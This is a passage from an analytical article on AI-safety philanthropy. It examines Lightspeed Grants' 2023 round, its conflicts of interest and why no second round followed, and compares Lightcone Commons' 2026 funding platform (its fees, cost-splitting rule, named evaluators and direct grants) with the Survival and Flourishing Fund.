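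Lightspeed may also not have increased Tallinn's total giving. SFF's own recommendations for the second half of 2023 were at the bottom of its announced range of $9 million to $21 million, and even with Lightspeed's added, the total was below the first half's $21 million. Tallinn could have moved money from SFF to Lightspeed. He could equally have planned to give less in the second half anyway, and without Lightspeed the individuals on its list might have received nothing.

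### People on both sides

The Long-Term Future Fund received $197,659 through Lightspeed and a recommendation for another $564,000 from SFF. Habryka, one of the fund's grantmakers, co-wrote its report with Bergal and others for the period up to April 2023, two months before Lightspeed opened. Because the fund makes grants itself, it could give some of the money to people Lightspeed's evaluators had turned down.

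Lightcone received nothing through Lightspeed. SFF recommended $410,000 for it in the parallel round, of which a Speculation Grant had already covered $250,000. Keeping Lightcone out of its own program avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, but Tallinn still funded both the grants and much of the organisation that distributed them.

Lightcone also had a commercial tie to SERI MATS. On the Manifund page, Habryka reported that Lighthaven had hosted three SERI MATS cohorts and had earned about $1.1 million over nine months from events and programs. A grant to SERI MATS could therefore help it pay Lightcone. In practice, the Speculation Grant covered the full recommendation, and MATS London had little use for a venue in California. Van Nostrand had a looser connection to Lightcone through a $25,000 grant in 2022, which SFF's running list describes as "c/o Lightcone".

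Ties like these are hard to avoid in a small field, so the main question is who recused themselves from which decisions. The Lightspeed Grants launch announcement contains no conflict-of-interest rule, and Lightcone does not seem to have published one since.

Lightcone could have copied SFF's rule or the Long-Term Future Fund's. The Long-Term Future Fund based its rule on a policy that treated an organisation as a fund member's own if it had employed the member in the past twelve months, or if the member volunteered for or advised it in a role like a board member's. Members could not propose grants to their own organisations, and they had to stay out of decisions on those grants unless they were arguing against them.

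A rule like that would probably have kept Habryka out of the decision on the Long-Term Future Fund. He may have recused himself anyway, but Lightcone has published no record of recusals.

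## 2024 to December 2026: no second round, then Lightcone Commons

### Why Lightspeed did not return

Habryka launched Lightspeed with later rounds in mind, but Lightcone never opened another under that name. When Hepburn asked why on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably in 2024, Habryka said that Lightcone had struggled to fund its own running costs and that the FTX estate had been suing it.

Habryka found it ironic that "funding coordination work doesn't seem to pay well". Open Philanthropy, which distributes much of Dustin Moskovitz's money and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, had told Lightcone that it would fund only work on LessWrong, and soon afterwards it stopped funding that too. The grant record largely supports Habryka's account. In October 2023, about two months after Lightspeed's decisions, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years.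 It described $370,000 of this as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. The remaining $2.59 million was for LessWrong and for exploring new projects, so the refusal may have been less complete than he remembered. But Lightspeed had already run a full round and needed steady funding, which a budget for exploration would hardly have provided.

In Lightcone's 2024 public appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that the organisation needed support from a broader community "more than in any previous year". Lightcone has attributed the loss of its former funders' money to political and institutional constraints on them, not to doubts about its work, but it has an incentive to favour that explanation because it is seeking donations.

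Habryka wrote less about the lawsuit, saying only that it had not combined well with distributing millions of dollars. Donors would presumably have hesitated to send grant money through an organisation that might owe FTX's creditors a large sum.

Habryka said Lightspeed had taken about eight months of staff time, much of it his own, besides the $100,000 in evaluator fees. He valued his time at about $700,000 a year to Lightcone, although he drew no salary because he was donating more to Lightcone than it would have paid him. If all eight months had been his, the round would have cost (8/12 × $700,000) + $100,000, or about $567,000. Other people's time presumably cost less, so the actual total was lower. Habryka thought Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to run more rounds. Much of that sum was the value of other work Lightcone would have had to give up, so it would have spent less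 than $500,000 in cash.

### The new platform and its funders

In July 2026 Habryka tried again with a platform that charges for its services, which he described in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Lightcone would hold a round every three months, and anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year could join as a funder. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due by about 23 October. Habryka expected the funders to distribute $15 million to $25 million in that round.

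| | Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | Lightcone Commons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money expected at launch | $5 million | $15–25 million in the first round |
| Planned wait after the deadline | About one month | About two months |
| Evaluators | About five, unnamed | Seven named for the first round |
| Evaluators' pay | $20,000 each | 2% of the money they direct |
| Shared costs | Split equally | Split in proportion to budgets |
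| Fast grants | SFF's Speculators, from their SFF budgets | Direct grantors, from budgets that funders give them |
| Who can receive money | Applicants | Applicants and anyone else an evaluator proposes |

Habryka had hoped that Lightspeed would attract many donors, and this time he had several. Tallinn had offered $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million, with $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. Two anonymous donors had offered at least $3 million and $2 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which makes grants for AI safety, planned to contribute about $2 million each. Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller had offered about $300,000 between them.

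These amounts total about $24.3 million, but all of them were tentative. Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on the other funders putting in $10 million, and they had offered $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz, their total would have fallen to $9.3 million, and Tallinn's condition might not have been met. The platform had more donors than Lightspeed, but most of the first round still depended on Tallinn and Moskovitz.

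Moskovitz's offer also partly reversed Open Philanthropy's withdrawal. Less than three years after the exit grant, he was preparing to fund Lightcone for the kind of work that Open Philanthropy had declined to support.

### Fees

Funders pay an extra 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to the evaluators and 3% to Lightcone. Lightcone charges its 3% even when a funder sends the money without its help, but it gives discounts to funders who distribute large amounts.

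At the full rate, Lightspeed's $9.62 million would have raised about $481,000, close to the $500,000 a year that Habryka had said he needed. Lightcone would have kept about $289,000, and the evaluators would have shared $192,000, nearly twice what Lightspeed paid them. A $20 million round would bring Lightcone $600,000, and four such rounds a year would bring $2.4 million. Actual income may be well below that, because Tallinn and Moskovitz had offered about three fifths of the money and are the most likely to qualify for discounts.

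A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked why an organisation that always seemed close to bankruptcy was starting a new funding platform. The reader argued that other organisations would be taking a risk by depending on Lightcone if it could not raise enough money to survive. The fees partly address this concern, since the platform can now pay for itself if enough money passes through it. Habryka also plans to release the code so that others can run their own copy, but he did not promise to do so before the first round.

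The fees also change the evaluators' incentives. If seven evaluators directed equal shares of a $20 million round, each would earn about $57,000. Habryka estimates that a new evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 hours each round. An evaluator earns an extra $20,000 by persuading a funder to hand over another $1 million, and nothing extra by advising the funder to keep it. But the fee does not depend on which projects the evaluator picks, and a funder who dislikes the picks can move the money elsewhere.

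### Splitting the bill

Each evaluator submits a "funding order", a ranking of where each further dollar should go. Funders can submit one too, or rank the evaluators and let them choose the projects. For example, a funder might give money to one evaluator up to some amount, then split the rest between that evaluator and a second.

When several funders want to support the same project, they pay in proportion to their total grantmaking budgets. In Habryka's example, one funder wants a project to receive $100,000 and another wants it to receive $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If their budgets are equal, the first pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000. Lightspeed's refunds would have given the same result.

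The two methods give different results when the budgets are unequal. If the first funder has three times as much to give as the second, the first gives $75,000 of the shared part and the second gives $25,000. The second funder's total is then $25,000 + $50,000 = $75,000.

An equal split would have been hard on the smaller donors. Suppose Tallinn, with $10 million, and Stuhlmüller, with $100,000, both wanted to give a project $200,000. If they split the cost equally, Stuhlmüller would have nothing left. Under the new rule, he would pay about $2,000 and could spend the other $98,000 on projects that Tallinn does not want to fund.

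A funder can still save money by leaving out a project that someone else is sure to support. The platform makes this easier, because funders can simulate the final split before they commit any money. It also makes the tactic easier to spot, because all funders and evaluators can by default see each evaluator's funding order. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the method somewhat, but that the others would notice.

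At the end of a round, every funder must approve the final result. If one changes a budget, the others may change theirs in response. Habryka thinks an endless cycle is unlikely, and says he would arrange a compromise or remove a funder if it happened. Once everyone has approved the result, the funders have two months to pay, and Lightcone will permanently exclude anyone who does not. This addresses one weakness of Lightspeed, which had no comparable rule for its funders. But the payment deadline does not make funders decide sooner. Waiting for Tallinn's decision was the main cause of delay in 2023, and the new platform has to wait for at least eight funders.

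### Evaluators and what they may fund

Habryka named the evaluators this time. The first round had Habryka himself; Mowshowitz; Yudkowsky; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI; Caleb Parikh, who runs the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund; and Van Nostrand, who had received three of Lightspeed's grants. Katja Grace of AI Impacts agreed to join later. Habryka also listed ten people he would like to recruit and said they had not agreed to anything.

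The names are public, so outsiders can look for conflicts of interest, of which there are several. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that Soares leads. Mowshowitz helps raise money for the policy group Balsa Research, which was seeking $650,000 in December 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Giving Tuesday*). Habryka runs Lightcone. The platform's announcement has no rule against recommending one's own organisation, although SFF's panel had one in 2021. Other participants can read an evaluator's ranking and object to it, but only the funders who rely on that evaluator can act on the objection.

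Evaluators may recommend any organisation or individual, including people who never applied. Lightcone also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and the site grantmaking.ai, so some people entered the round without filling in another form. The round's own form asks what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, and who is involved. It also asks for some logistical details.

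As at Lightspeed, nobody can veto a grant. Habryka defends this by arguing that people with very different worldviews should be able to criticise each other's plans and still share the cost of what they agree on. Lightcone can refuse to process a payment, but the funder can then send the money directly. There is still a risk, therefore, that one enthusiast will fund something everyone else considers harmful.

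Lightcone's staff have some influence before the evaluators start. They read each application as it arrives and add several one-to-five-star ratings, subject tags and a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. One commenter on *Lightcone Commons* asked whether these ratings would steer the money according to the staff's own criteria. They could, because evaluators don't have to read every application. If an application falls outside every evaluator's specialty, the staff may be the only people who read it closely.

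### Fast grants and ordinary waits

Direct grants replace Lightspeed's venture grants. One person still decides alone, but the budget now comes from a funder on the platform. The funder can check each grant, have Lightcone's staff do a simple check, or let the money go out immediately.

If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round allocates $30,000, the project gets another $20,000. If the round allocates nothing, the project keeps its $10,000 and the grantor has $10,000 less to spend.

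Unlike Alice at SFF, a direct grantor cannot automatically end up with a larger budget than they started with. Habryka instead encourages funders to add money for grantors whose choices prove especially valuable, and to refund part of a grant that the round almost supported. This removes the multiplier, but popular applicants are still the safest choice for a grantor who wants a full refund. The new system relies on funders' judgement instead of SFF's formula, so it will work only if they review old grants.

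Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round. For later rounds, he wanted most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

The main round is slower than Lightspeed's was meant to be. A commenter calculated that applicants would wait two to five months, and called this slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that only the first round had a fixed closing date, and that later waits would average about two months. But the announcement told anyone who missed the August deadline to expect an answer around 23 January, so someone who applied to the main round on 24 August would wait the five months the commenter had calculated. Habryka hopes to hold monthly rounds from early 2027, which he thinks would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. He also said he would be surprised if the platform did not become the fastest funder of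 its size, though he had been similarly confident about Lightspeed's dates.

Another commenter, who lives in India, challenged the warning that Lightcone could almost never send grants there or to Russia. They suggested paying Indian researchers under service contracts, which they argued fall outside India's law on foreign donations. Habryka said he would look into it. In mid-November, Lightcone Commons' call for applications still included the warning.

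### Beside the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn now funds two overlapping systems, as he did in 2023. His conditional $10 million for the first round equals about 29% of the total SFF recommended in 2025. Neither he nor Habryka has said whether that money would otherwise have gone to SFF.

SFF's 2026 round shows why an evaluator might welcome an alternative. Mowshowitz, an SFF evaluator for the fourth time, reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the panel had over 200 applications even after SFF had filtered out those without an initial endorsement. SFF suggested spending 30 hours on the round, which works out at nine minutes per application before any meetings. He spent longer and still felt short of time. He wrote that nobody could keep so many applications in mind, and that the process "was clearly breaking down".

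He also saw improvements at SFF, which had more money, better tools (including AI tools), and much stronger applicants than before. He would gladly have given the applicants he chose far more than the round had available.

Lightcone Commons spares evaluators much of this work. They don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and Mowshowitz planned to ignore most projects outside his main interests. This should improve the evaluations they do write. An unusual application needs only one supporter, but letting evaluators skip applications could leave some fields without a reader, since most of the first evaluators are known for their work on AI.

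Habryka dropped several other SFF practices. His platform has no special tracks for particular subjects and no separate treatment for matching pledges, under which a grant depends on the recipient raising money elsewhere. A project also does not need a Speculation Grant to compete on equal terms.

Someone involved in running SFF's rounds corrected some of Habryka's comparisons in the comments, which made the two systems look more alike than he had first suggested. SFF evaluators can admit an application that has no Speculation Grant if it arrived before the deadline and they evaluate it themselves. They have to skim all the applications, but not study each one. SFF has no compulsory scoring rubric, but it does have a checklist of seven features of useful notes, which an AI tool uses to suggest improvements. Habryka changed his wording, but said he still would not tell applicants that a Speculation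 Grant was optional "in any meaningful way".

SFF's Speculation Grants continue alongside Lightcone Commons. Habryka expected "some allowance" for Speculators to spend their SFF budgets on the platform's applicants. Speculation Grants were Lightspeed's only source of fast grants in 2023, but Lightcone Commons can operate without them.

Mowshowitz called the platform "a strong implementation of an urgently needed and excellent idea". He knows the method unusually well, but he was also one of the evaluators and stood to earn 2% of whatever he directed. His main argument was that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would soon be able to sell shares and give away a great deal of money. He expected busy new donors to choose safe, well-known charities, hand the decision to cautious institutions, or be swayed by people who were good at asking. He worried that evaluators might stop hearing honest opinions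 if everyone they met might want a grant. This had not happened to him at SFF, but he intended to watch for it.

### The first round and after

By mid-November 2026, Lightcone had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*. It missed the October target by about three weeks at most, if at all. Lightspeed never had such a report. Funders and evaluators on the platform may publish their own choices but do not have to.

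Smaller funds have begun to use the platform. It has no special tracks of its own, but individual funders can evidently create something close to one. The nonprofit Ought sponsors an Epistemics Fund, whose applicants automatically enter the standard round as well (Lightcone Commons, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*). Max Harms, who runs a fund for research on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept correction, planned to award a number of very small grants through the platform, separately from his prizes for finished research (Harms 2026, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*).

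Anthropic went public that autumn, so some of the new donors Mowshowitz was expecting may soon arrive. But depending on money from AI companies could also hurt the platform. Austin Chen, whose program Manifund supplied some of its applications, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance at 10% or higher. A crash that large could leave both of the platform's largest funders with less to give at the same time.
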